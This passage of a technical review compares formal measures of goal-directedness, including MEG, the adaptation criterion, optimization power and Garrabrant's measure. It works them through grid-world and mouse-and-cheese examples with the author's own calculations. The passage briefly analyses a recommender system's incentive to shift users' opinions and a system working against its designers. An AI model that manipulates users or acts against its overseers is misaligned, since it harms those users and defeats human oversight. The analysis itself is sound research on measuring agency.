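| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

According to the paper, known-utility MEG falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of optimization. Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well.

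The summary doesn't quite fit the figures, because known-utility MEG rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grows from three squares to four. The paper doesn't explain this rise. In theory, an exactly optimal policy's score depends only on how many other policies are *exactly* as good, and a larger goal region need not add such ties at every step (own working). The search for an infinite β may also have stopped early.

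The one-square result is also odd. The network should be able to represent something close to the real reward, so the unknown-utility score should be at least about 37.8, but it averaged 34.3. This makes sense only because the algorithm gives a lower bound, so differences of one or two nats in the unknown-utility column mean little.

The other experiment mixed random actions into the policy.

| Rate of random actions | Known utility | Unknown utility |
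|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns fall toward zero, as expected, but known-utility MEG falls very fast, from at least 16.8 for the optimal policies to 2.4 for a policy that acts at random a tenth of the time. The three buttons show how this can happen. If they are worth 0, 3.99 and 4, always pressing the best one scores 1.10, but pressing the worst one 1% of the time lowers the score to 0.36 (own working), because a much more random policy that hardly distinguishes the top two buttons then earns the same average utility. Slips near a cliff also lose a lot of utility, which probably explains much of the drop.

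The score changes even more sharply at an exact tie. Always pressing the best button scores 1.10 if the second button is worth 3.99, but 0.41 if it is worth 4 (own working). In bits, the score falls from 1.58 to 0.58, the same one-bit drop that Yudkowsky's measure shows when two outcomes tie.

Known-utility MEG also rises slightly between random-action rates of 0.8 and 0.9. The policy may have become slightly worse than random, perhaps by walking along the cliff more often than a random walker would, and this would register as goal-directedness because the measure is unsigned. Since the values are so small, an incomplete search could also explain the rise.

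The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 for the same policy matters more than these irregularities. The 2.4 is for the reward the designers wrote down. Some utility function predicts the moves very well, as the 26.1 shows, but that function need not resemble anything the designers wanted.

### Choosing the variables

MacDermott and colleagues leave actions out of the targets so that deterministic policies don't automatically get the maximum score. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

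Leaving actions out of the utility function excludes some behaviour. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, for example, the triangle ran in circles around a ring of squares. In the long run, no utility function over squares makes circling the only best policy, because moving back and forth between the best pair of neighbouring squares earns at least as much (own working). A system that circles therefore stays below the maximum score, even though it is completely predictable.

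The score will also be misleadingly low if the analyst misses the variable that the system is optimizing. Coarse variables can lower it too. If the analyst records only whether a button gave any reward, a system that always presses the best of three buttons, worth 0, 3 and 4, scores 0.41 instead of 1.10 (own calculation). MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not evidence that it is absent.

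Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further question about how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or just to claim it. If the grid only ever contains one piece, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. MEG can't distinguish them without an environment in which they would lead to different behaviour. This seriously limits its use for finding out *what* a system wants, but is less of a problem for measuring how strongly the system's behaviour points toward some goal in the group.

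They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result describes the relation between a system and the model used to observe it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly concludes that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary reference point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this dependence as an advantage, since MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals.

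These positions are closer than they sound. MEG depends on the choice of variables much as speed depends on the frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. But physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, while MEG has almost nothing similar for converting scores between sets of variables. Under a strict condition, the theorem about intermediate variables shows which of two scores must be at least as high as the other. Otherwise, two analysts who use different variables have no way to reconcile their scores.

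### Where the system goes, and what an observer can test

MEG averages over only the situations that arise under a policy. Two robots could have identical policies except at the entrance to a building, where one turns left and the other right. Both would walk purposefully in the left wing and wander at random in the right wing. If each makes 101 four-way choices, including the first, the robot that turns left could score up to 140, while the one that turns right could score at most 1.4 (own working).

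A goal that fits an agent's behaviour well in familiar situations may also fail to predict it in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after interventions on the environment, to separate real goals from ones that happened to fit, but they leave this for future work.

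Even without interventions, the analyst needs to be able to run different policies in the environment. An average over recorded runs can replace the observed policy in the formula, but finding the policies to compare it with requires knowing what other choices would have led to. Large problems may also require too much computation.

The calculation is harder when the environment contains other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in a grid, each able to observe the other's decisions, and argue that this creates a loop in the causal model that makes the calculation intractable. Splitting the interaction into time steps removes the loop, and if the second mouse's policy is fixed, it can be treated as part of the first mouse's environment. The calculation is still hard if the second mouse would adapt to the first one's policy, because the analyst must then decide how the second mouse would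 respond to every policy being compared.

Another complaint is that a system may perform poorly because it lacks ability, not interest. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with the best it could do given its abilities. A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, 0 means it performs at random, and a negative score means it does worse than random.

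MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply MEG to utility functions over a network's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are small models trained to decode a network's beliefs and plans from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and the agent's planned moves.

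Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given only a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. That counts against reading goals directly from weights, but it doesn't test probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read one network's activity while it runs.

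## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

MEG scores a system's behaviour in the situations it actually encounters. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation criterion instead depends on whether the system would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition builds on Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. If a mouse turns right because it expects to find cheese there, it should stop turning right once it learns that the cheese has moved.

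### Causal models with mechanisms

A *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a random term. The paper's main example is an icy grid of three squares with a mouse in the middle one. The model has three variables:

- D is the direction the mouse chooses, left or right.
- X is the square it reaches. X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the other way.
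- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

D affects X, and X affects U. The probabilities p and q are fixed parts of the equations, so nothing in this model can respond to a change in them. To make such responses possible, Kenton and colleagues adapt a construction for situations with several decision-makers from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which was unpublished at the time. The construction gives each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the usual place of the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the slipperiness of the ice to the decision rule means that the mouse would choose a different rule if the slipperiness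 were different.

Aiming right is best if p and q are both above one half or both below it. If only one of them is above one half, aiming left is best.

| p | q | Chance of cheese, aiming right | Chance of cheese, aiming left (own working) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change starts aiming left, so the model needs an arrow from the cheese to the rule. The third row gives the same result for the ice. In the last row, the cheese has become less predictable but aiming right is still best, so an experimenter who tried only that change would see no adaptation, even from a perfectly rational mouse.

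Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. The physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents violate this assumption because their decision rules depend on how the rest of the world works. Kenton and colleagues use these violations to find agents.

### Letting the system learn of the change

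Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if agents can take it into account, and *post-policy* if it surprises them, as polishing the ice for a single trial would. In a model with mechanisms, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism and a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable.

To apply the definition, a user must make a lasting change to a mechanism and give the system a way to learn of it. The user must then wait until the system's behaviour settles and watch enough trials to estimate its new rule. An exact measurement would take infinitely many trials. People are the easiest subjects, because the user can tell them what has changed. A frozen policy can't learn of the change unless the user counts its training process as part of the system.

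This makes a negative result hard to interpret. A system that doesn't adapt may be indifferent to the consequences, but it may also have missed the change or found that its old rule was still the best one.

A rule can't respond to a probability directly, but an arrow between mechanisms can summarise a learning process that the model omits. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward each time. The odds of a reward affect what the program receives in round one, which affects its policy in round two. If the modeller leaves out round one, the model has a direct arrow from the odds to the policy.

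Later work extends the framework to more complicated cases. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers interventions that only some of the agents know about, such as a new tax that one firm has heard of and its rival hasn't. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli apply mechanism variables to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave another one behind. The model has an arrow from the player's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the choice itself comes after the prediction and can't cause it.

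### Finding the decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding agents by experiment:

1. Take any two variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the two, and see whether the probabilities of the other change. If they do under any setting of the rest, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, make everything that W directly affects ignore W. Keep the arrow as a candidate if V's mechanism still responds to W's.
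3. Now make everything that V directly affects ignore V. If V's mechanism still responds to W's, reject the candidate, because the response can't be for the sake of V's effects.
4. Call the remaining candidates *terminal* arrows. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, then V is a decision and W is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

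The changes in steps 2 and 3 must be lasting ones too, so that the system can learn of them.

On the icy grid, the arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal because U has no effects to remove, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese if its direction no longer influenced where it ends up. The arrow from the ice to the rule fails step 2 because the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice is if its position made no difference to whether it eats. The procedure therefore identifies D as a decision and U as a utility, while the position X is only a means.

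The procedure would give different results for other mice (own working). A mouse that simply liked the right-hand square would ignore the cheese but respond to the ice even after step 2, so X would be its utility. A mouse with a fixed reflex to walk toward the smell of cheese would respond to the cheese even when its steps had no effect on where it ended up, so step 3 would reject that arrow and the procedure would find no decision. This seems right for a reflex, but a real mouse might also keep walking toward the smell out of habit, and the procedure would then exclude it too.

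Another algorithm goes in the opposite direction, from a graph with known decisions and utilities to the mechanisms that each decision rule should respond to. Under suitable conditions the two translations undo each other, so a modeller can describe the same system in physical terms or in terms of decisions.

### What the theorems assume

The main theorem states that the procedure recovers the correct graph if the real system is a game that satisfies five assumptions:

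1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected piece of the graph, separate from every other agent's.
2. Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, given the other agents' policies.
3. Agents choose between equally good rules in a fixed order, so they never switch without a reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms.
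5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem shows that the experiments are enough to tell which variables are decisions and which agent makes each one. It doesn't show that adaptation is the correct test of agency, because it assumes that the system already consists of rational agents.

The procedure can still detect a decision under weaker conditions, though it may also find decisions where there are none. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and the agent must care about it enough for it to shape behaviour. The experimenter also needs a change that alters the best policy and to which the agent can respond. The framework of Hammond and colleagues allows agents to settle for a good enough policy, which makes adaptation harder to see. A mouse that accepts any policy within 0.4 of the best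 expected utility does not have to adapt at all on the icy grid in the first three rows of the table (own working).

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the first assumption. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without knowing the person's preferences, and both have the same utility. The procedure attributes all the decisions to a single agent. In the other example, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both. The procedure doesn't detect the first agent, which can benefit only by getting the second to change its policy, like a customer who complains so that a shop will change its habits.

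### Errors in earlier models

The paper applies the method to several published models, some by its co-author Tom Everitt. One concerns content recommenders, which may push users toward extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks *predicted* by a model of the user's original opinions. In their graph, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, but the changed opinions don't affect predicted clicks. They therefore concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

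The conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers trained the user model on past clicks, people's reactions to recommended content have already shaped the predictions. An arrow then runs from the mechanism of the changed opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. The recommender would adapt to how its content influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. If the predictions come from some other procedure, the first arrow may be missing and the original conclusion may hold. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues trust this kind of incentive analysis only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

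They also correct a 2021 model by Langlois and Everitt in which a human can override an agent's actions. The original graph showed the agent's policy as an ordinary variable, and an arrow into it could suggest that the agent sees, before acting, whether a human will override it. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the current state. Its decision rule still depends on the mechanism of overriding, so it can learn how humans tend to intervene without knowing what they will do this time.

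The hardest case is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 1 and 3. If the rewards are swapped, the critic revises its predictions and the actor changes its action. But if someone holds the critic's predictions fixed during the swap, the actor keeps choosing the same action (own working). The procedure therefore identifies two agents, an actor that maximises predicted reward and a critic that maximises accuracy.

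Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one could plausibly draw the same system with the critic as the only agent. Standard incentive analysis of that graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense. The two-agent graph avoids this mistake because the analysis applies only to graphs with one agent, but it doesn't explain why the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

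### Agents at different levels of detail

Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser model, with no critic and a single agent that maximises reward, also describes the actor-critic system. They didn't prove that the two models were compatible, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) do so in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction if it gives the right probabilities after interventions as well as before them. Intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it in the coarse model. They show that this holds for the one-step actor-critic system and that the combined agent chooses the best action for the actual reward.

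The result holds only if the critic is also right about actions the actor never takes. If two actions have true rewards of 1 and 3 but the critic predicts 1 and 0, the actor always takes the first action, and the critic predicts its reward correctly. Each is doing as well as it can given the other, but the pair earns 1 instead of 3 (own working).

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that if none of the parts that make up a decision in the coarse model ever adapts, the whole doesn't adapt either, so the group can't be an agent. One condition is that the coarse model must distinguish all the situations that the parts respond to differently. For example, suppose a machine always goes left at a red light and right at a blue one. A model that records only "coloured light" would show it going left more often whenever red lights became more common, which could be mistaken for adaptation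 (own working).

Even with accurate models, the choice of variables affects which one counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it instead omits the reading, the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing that kind of thermometer. None of these descriptions is unreasonable, so which part counts as the agent depends on which parts the model includes.

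### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues object that the verdict depends on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms, and that the definition gives no rule for choosing them. In their mouse example, one can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism, because it determines how eating depends on the direction the mouse takes. Their measure, MEG, gives the same score either way.

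Kenton and colleagues describe repeated trials in which an ordinary variable can take a new value each time, while a mechanism stays the same until someone changes it. On this reading, the side the cheese is on is an ordinary variable if it changes from trial to trial.

The user must then decide how long a trial lasts. Suppose someone moves the cheese every night, and each day the mouse explores until it finds the cheese and then keeps returning to it. If a trial is a single trip, the cheese's position is a mechanism and the mouse adapts to it. If a trial is a whole day, the mouse discovers the position during the trial, and "explore, then return" is a policy that may never change (own working). Both descriptions are legitimate, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

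MacDermott and colleagues also dislike the assumption that utilities are variables in the world. They prefer to treat a utility as a hypothesis about the system, which the observer adds to the model. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar change for a different reason, defining utilities as functions of the variables. If each utility were a separate variable, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the others. But this is impossible if, for example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, because the two utilities are logically linked.

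Any system is perfectly rational if its utility is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such empty attributions of goals by calling an agent *non-trivial* only if its decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Adaptation therefore remains part of their account.

### Degrees and practicality

Another objection is that the definition only classifies a system as an agent or not. MacDermott and colleagues think a measure of degrees of agency fits Dennett's view better, since he saw no sharp line between agents and other things. A voting experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests one way to measure these degrees. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well treating each country as a single agent with its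 own utility function predicted the results.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country behaves much like one agent under the first two methods but not under the third. The error varies by degree, but it also depends on the chosen form of utility function and on how well the researchers' neural network learned to translate citizens' preferences into a country's. A large error could therefore mean that the translation is hard to learn.

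*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which Everitt also co-wrote, also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It adjusts for ability, so a system that measures blocks badly can still count as fully goal-directed when it builds a poor tower. The adaptation criterion makes no such adjustment, so it can't distinguish a system that tries to adapt and fails from one that is indifferent to the outcome.

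MacDermott and colleagues also complain that the procedure is hard to use in practice. The icy grid has six variables with mechanisms included, so there are 30 possible arrows to test. A model with ten ordinary variables has 20 with mechanisms included, and 380 possible arrows. To rule out one arrow, the experimenter has to try every combination of settings for the other 18 variables, which is 262,144 if each has only two settings (own working). The system might need to relearn its policy for many of these combinations. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods exist. They also recommend the procedure for thought experiments and use it that way in their own examples. Someone interested in one suspected goal could test a few well-chosen changes instead of working out the full graph.

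### True and spurious goals

MacDermott and colleagues concede that tests based on interventions have one advantage, because they may distinguish a system's true goals from goals that only happened to fit its behavior.

Suppose the cheese has always been on the right, and two mice always aim right. One wants the cheese and the other likes the right-hand square. MEG gives both mice 0.69 for either goal, because the two goals have coincided so far. If someone moves the cheese permanently to the left, the first mouse learns to aim left and the second doesn't (own working), so the adaptation criterion distinguishes them.

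In this example, recalculating MEG after the intervention would not distinguish the two mice. The mouse that likes the right-hand square now avoids the cheese as consistently as it can, but its score for the cheese goal is still 0.69 because MEG is unsigned. Using the optional minus sign for policies that do worse than random would distinguish them. So would fitting a single rationality parameter to equal amounts of behaviour from before and after the move, which gives a score of 0.69 to the mouse that wants cheese and zero to the other (own working).

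## All five definitions applied to a mouse looking for cheese

A mouse smells cheese on its left or right and then takes one step. This example is small enough to calculate exact numbers. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse steps toward it with probability q. The two outcomes are cheese, with a utility of +1, and no cheese, with a utility of −1. The default is a mouse that moves at random, which finds the cheese half the time.

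Four of the mice differ only in q, which is 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0. A fifth ignores the smell and always goes left. It gets the cheese as often as the random mouse, although its movements are completely predictable.

| Mouse | Chance of cheese | Expected optimization power (bits) | MEG for the cheese (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
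| Usually toward (q = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random (q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always away (q = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues published MEG scores of 0.69 and 0.19 nats for the first two mice. Their theorem on the highest and lowest possible scores also determines the MEG scores of the random mouse and the mouse that always steps away. We calculated the other scores ourselves.

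### Where the numbers come from

Finding the cheese counts as 1 bit of optimization power, because a random mouse does that well half the time. Missing it counts as 0 bits, because every outcome is at least that good. If the mouse finds the cheese with probability q, its average optimization power is q bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the same kind of average for actions with uncertain results.

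For MEG, the policy that best predicts a mouse has the same chance of cheese as the mouse itself. For the first four mice, that policy is simply the mouse's own, so

MEG = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The always-left mouse steps toward the cheese on half its trials. Assuming that it is looking for cheese with any given level of competence predicts its steps no better than random guessing, so the mouse scores zero.

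For q = 0.8, the published rationality parameter is log 2. The paper gives the predicting policy's expected utility as 0.8, but that is the mouse's chance of getting the cheese. With utilities of +1 and −1, the policy's expected utility is 0.6 (my calculation). The slip doesn't affect the score.

Garrabrant's measure, for a mouse that does better than chance, is

½ log₂ (1 / 2q) + ½ log₂ (1 / 2(1 − q))

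The second term grows without limit as q approaches 1. For a mouse that does worse than chance, the score equals the negative of its MEG.

As in the three-button example, fixing the rationality parameter at 1 makes the result depend on the scale of the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues report that doubling the utilities raises the average log probability of the mouse's steps from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, which makes the mouse look more goal-directed. Those figures fit the mouse that always steps toward the cheese. For the 0.8 mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing at −0.69 (own working), so this mouse looks less goal-directed.

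### Half a bit for luck

The random mouse scores half a bit of optimization power because Yudkowsky's formula adds for lucky finds and subtracts nothing for misses. Subtracting the default's score changes the column to 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.5 and 0, which is half the change in expected utility for each mouse (own working). Earlier, the measure ranked a worse gamble above a better one. That can't happen here because it requires at least three outcomes.

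The size of the unearned credit depends on how the outcomes are divided up. When ten trials are scored separately, the random mouse averages 5 bits in total and the 0.8 mouse averages 8. If the outcome is the total number of pieces of cheese found in ten trials, the averages fall to 1.08 and 4.75 bits. The mouse that always finds the cheese gets 10 bits either way (own working).

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also suggests judging a plan by how small a share of possible plans have expected utility at least as high. A mouse with two smells and two moves has four fixed plans: toward, away, always left and always right. No other plan does as well as "toward", so it scores 2 bits. "Always left" scores 0.42 bits and "away" scores 0. The 0.8 mouse also scores 2 bits, since "toward" is the only fixed plan that does at least as well.

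Including random plans gives the first two mice different scores again. If every probability of stepping toward the cheese is equally likely for each smell, the 0.8 mouse scores 3.64 bits and the perfect mouse scores infinity (own working). The score now depends on the probability distribution over plans, which seems no easier to choose than a default distribution over outcomes.

### The mouse that always steps away

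The mouse that never gets the cheese has the highest possible MEG, 1 bit, and the lowest score on the other two measures. MEG is unsigned, so this score means only that the mouse's steps depend on the cheese as strongly as they can, whether they lead toward it or away from it.

Yudkowsky's measure does depend on the direction, because the preference ordering is an input. Reversing the ordering gives each mouse 1 − q bits, so the mouse that avoids the cheese scores 1 and the perfect mouse scores 0.

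With the optional minus sign for policies that do worse than random, the MEG column becomes 1, 0.28, 0, −1 and 0, which ranks the five mice in the same order as Garrabrant's measure. Most of this disagreement is about the sign, and someone worried about a capable system working against its designers might well prefer to leave it out.

Garrabrant's measure also has two versions for negative scores. The one in the table treats a loss as accidental. The other, for deliberate sabotage, measures how far one must move the default to do at least as badly. Under that version, the mouse that always steps away scores minus infinity instead of −1 (own working). Choosing between them requires knowing whether the mouse misses on purpose, which a measure of goal-directedness was supposed to help determine.

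### One divergence in two directions

MEG and Garrabrant's measure take the KL divergence between the same two distributions in opposite directions, so they are nearly equal for a mouse that is barely better than chance and differ more as the mouse improves.

| Chance of cheese | MEG (bits, own working) | Garrabrant's measure (bits, own working) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
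| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

Suppose an observer is comparing the hypothesis that a mouse moves at random with the hypothesis that it finds the cheese with probability q. MEG is the average evidence per trial for the second hypothesis when the second is true, and Garrabrant's measure is the average evidence per trial for the first when the first is true. If q is 1, each time a perfect mouse finds the cheese, the odds that it is perfect rather than random double, so MEG is 1 bit. But a random mouse will eventually miss, and one miss rules out the hypothesis that it is perfect, so Garrabrant's measure is infinite.

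Half of all random mice would have made the same single step as the perfect mouse, so the infinite score doesn't mean that the step was remarkable.

### A move that no mouse makes

All these scores assume that the mouse has two possible moves. It could also be allowed to stay where it is, though none of the five ever does. If the default then chooses among the three moves at random, its chance of reaching the cheese falls to one third.

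The perfect mouse's score rises from 1 to 1.58 bits on both optimization power and MEG. The random mouse, which still steps left or right with equal probability, scores 0.08 bits on MEG and on Garrabrant's measure, because it finds the cheese more often than it would by choosing randomly among all three moves. The MEG score of the mouse that always steps away falls from 1 to 0.58 bits, because staying put would also miss the cheese, which makes the cheese easier to avoid. All these figures are this report's own calculations.

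The mouse's behaviour has not changed. Whether it could have stayed put is a fact about the mouse, but a record of its steps doesn't show it. We can usually find this out for an animal. For a more complicated system, whoever lists the "possible actions" has much more choice about what to include.

If the default is to stay put, any mouse that ever finds the cheese has infinite expected optimization power. Garrabrant's measure still gives imperfect mice finite scores, 2.32 bits for the 0.8 mouse and 1 bit for the random one (own calculation).

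### Two smells are too few for the device-or-agent test

The difficulty appears even with a simpler prior than the one Orseau and colleagues use. Suppose the devices are the four fixed rules, each with weight 1/4, and the only agent wants cheese and never makes a mistake. Once a mouse has stepped toward the cheese for both smells, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of an agent, and they stay there however long the observer watches (own working).

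The agent class could instead have four equally weighted goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it, being on the left and being on the right. Each fixed rule would then be the best policy for exactly one goal. The odds would be 1 to 1 for every mouse that follows a fixed rule, because the two classes would contain the same behaviour under different names.

Orseau and colleagues' own formulas allow for errors and give odds that change with more data. The next table applies them to 100 trials, 50 with each smell, in which each mouse succeeds at exactly its long-run rate. The device class reacts only to the current smell, and the agent class has one goal, the cheese.

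| Mouse | Verdict after 100 trials (own working) |
|---|---|
| Always toward | Agent, 26 to 1 |
| Usually toward (q = 0.8) | Agent, 5 to 1 |
| Random | Agent, 4 to 1 |
| Always away | Agent, 26 to 1 |
| Always left | Device, about 4 × 10²⁷ to 1 |

The third row is surprising, since the published test gave a 92% probability of "device" to a triangle moving at random. The row comes out this way because the device class has a separate unknown success rate for each smell, while the agent class has only one. The test therefore somewhat favors "agent" for any mouse that does equally well on both sides, even one that performs at chance. The test has no hypothesis of pure coin-flipping, which would beat the agent class by 8 to 1 on this record.

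The odds for the perfect mouse also grow slowly. After 20 trials they are 5.8 to 1, whereas the earlier system with ten lamp colours reached 2,800 to 1 after 20 button presses. The two cases differ only in the number of different situations.

The overwhelming verdict on the always-left mouse depends on the list of goals leaving out being on the left. If the agent class gives half its weight to that goal, the same 100 steps favour an agent by 13 to 1 (own working). MEG also depends on the choice of goal. For the goal of being on the left, this mouse scores the full 1 bit and the other four score zero.

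### A longer corridor

Flint's definition can't be applied when the mouse takes only one step, because the trial leaves no time to disturb the mouse and let it recover.

MacDermott and colleagues also describe a longer corridor, with cheese at one end or the other, in which the mouse smells the direction of the cheese again before its second step. Take five squares, start the mouse in the middle, let it keep walking until it reaches the cheese, and suppose that it then stops. A step into the end wall leaves it where it is. There are ten arrangements of mouse and cheese, and in two of them, the target set, the mouse is at the cheese. (Flint would want the mouse's body and the corridor in the description as well.)

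| Mouse | Average steps to the cheese (own working) | Chance of arriving within six steps (own working) |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward | 2 | 1 |
| Usually toward (q = 0.8) | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| Random | 14 | 0.45 |
| Always away | Never arrives | 0 |
| Always left | 2 if the cheese is on the left, otherwise never | 0.5 |

As the disturbance, the experimenter picks up the mouse partway through and puts it on another square. The perfect mouse recovers in at most four steps. The random mouse also reaches the cheese with certainty if there is no time limit, from any square and after being moved any finite number of times. It therefore belongs to an optimizing system by Flint's definition, although its steps show no sign of being aimed at the cheese.

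The random mouse qualifies because we assume that it stops when it finds the cheese. If the mice keep following their rules after reaching it, the random mouse spends only a fifth of its time at the cheese in the long run, compared with three quarters for the 0.8 mouse (own working). A time limit of six steps would also separate them. Whether the random mouse qualifies therefore depends on a stopping rule and a time limit, neither of which was needed in the one-step version.

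Moving the mouse also reveals a difference that would not appear in an undisturbed run from the middle. Suppose a mouse smells the cheese once, at the start, and then takes two steps in that direction without smelling again. From the middle, it takes the same steps as the perfect mouse, and both score 2 bits on optimization power and on MEG if they have two steps (own working). If someone moves it to the far end after its first step, it takes one more step and stops three squares short of the cheese. Starting both mice at the far end would reveal the same weakness, as expected from Kosoy's argument about perturbations.

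### Reversing the steps

None of these tables shows whether a mouse adapts. Kenton and colleagues stipulate that their mouse on the ice would adapt. The criterion can't be applied to the five mice here until someone either stipulates whether they would adapt or runs the experiment.

Two mice always step toward the cheese. An experimenter then installs a moving floor for many trials, which carries a mouse left whenever it steps right and right whenever it steps left. At first both mice miss every time. One then learns to step away from the smell, which now brings it to the cheese, while the other goes on as before. Only the mouse that relearns meets the adaptation criterion.

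Once the experiment has been run, some of the other measures also distinguish the two mice. On the trials after relearning, the first mouse scores 1 bit of optimization power and the second scores 0. Garrabrant's measure gives infinity for the first and −1 for the second. Unsigned MEG still gives both mice 1 bit. All of these values are this report's own calculations.

The result of the device-or-agent test changes the most. Suppose its record includes 100 trials before the reversal and 100 after the first mouse has relearned, with equal numbers of each smell, and suppose the devices can react to the floor as well as to the smell. The odds that the first mouse is an agent are then about 34,000 to 1, and the odds that the second is a device are more than 10⁵⁴ to 1. The same formula could barely distinguish the 0.8 mouse from the random one, because that record had no trials in which wanting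 cheese and following a habit lead to different steps.

The criterion can also identify an agent where the first table shows no sign of one. Suppose the always-left mouse wants cheese but can't smell. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, left is as good as right, so the mouse's MEG is zero. If the cheese starts appearing on the right nine times in ten, the mouse learns to go right and so passes the adaptation test. Its MEG rises to 1 bit, but only if the model leaves out smell. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the mouse could smell would calculate 0.53 bits, because the mouse would seem to ignore the scent one time in ten (own working).

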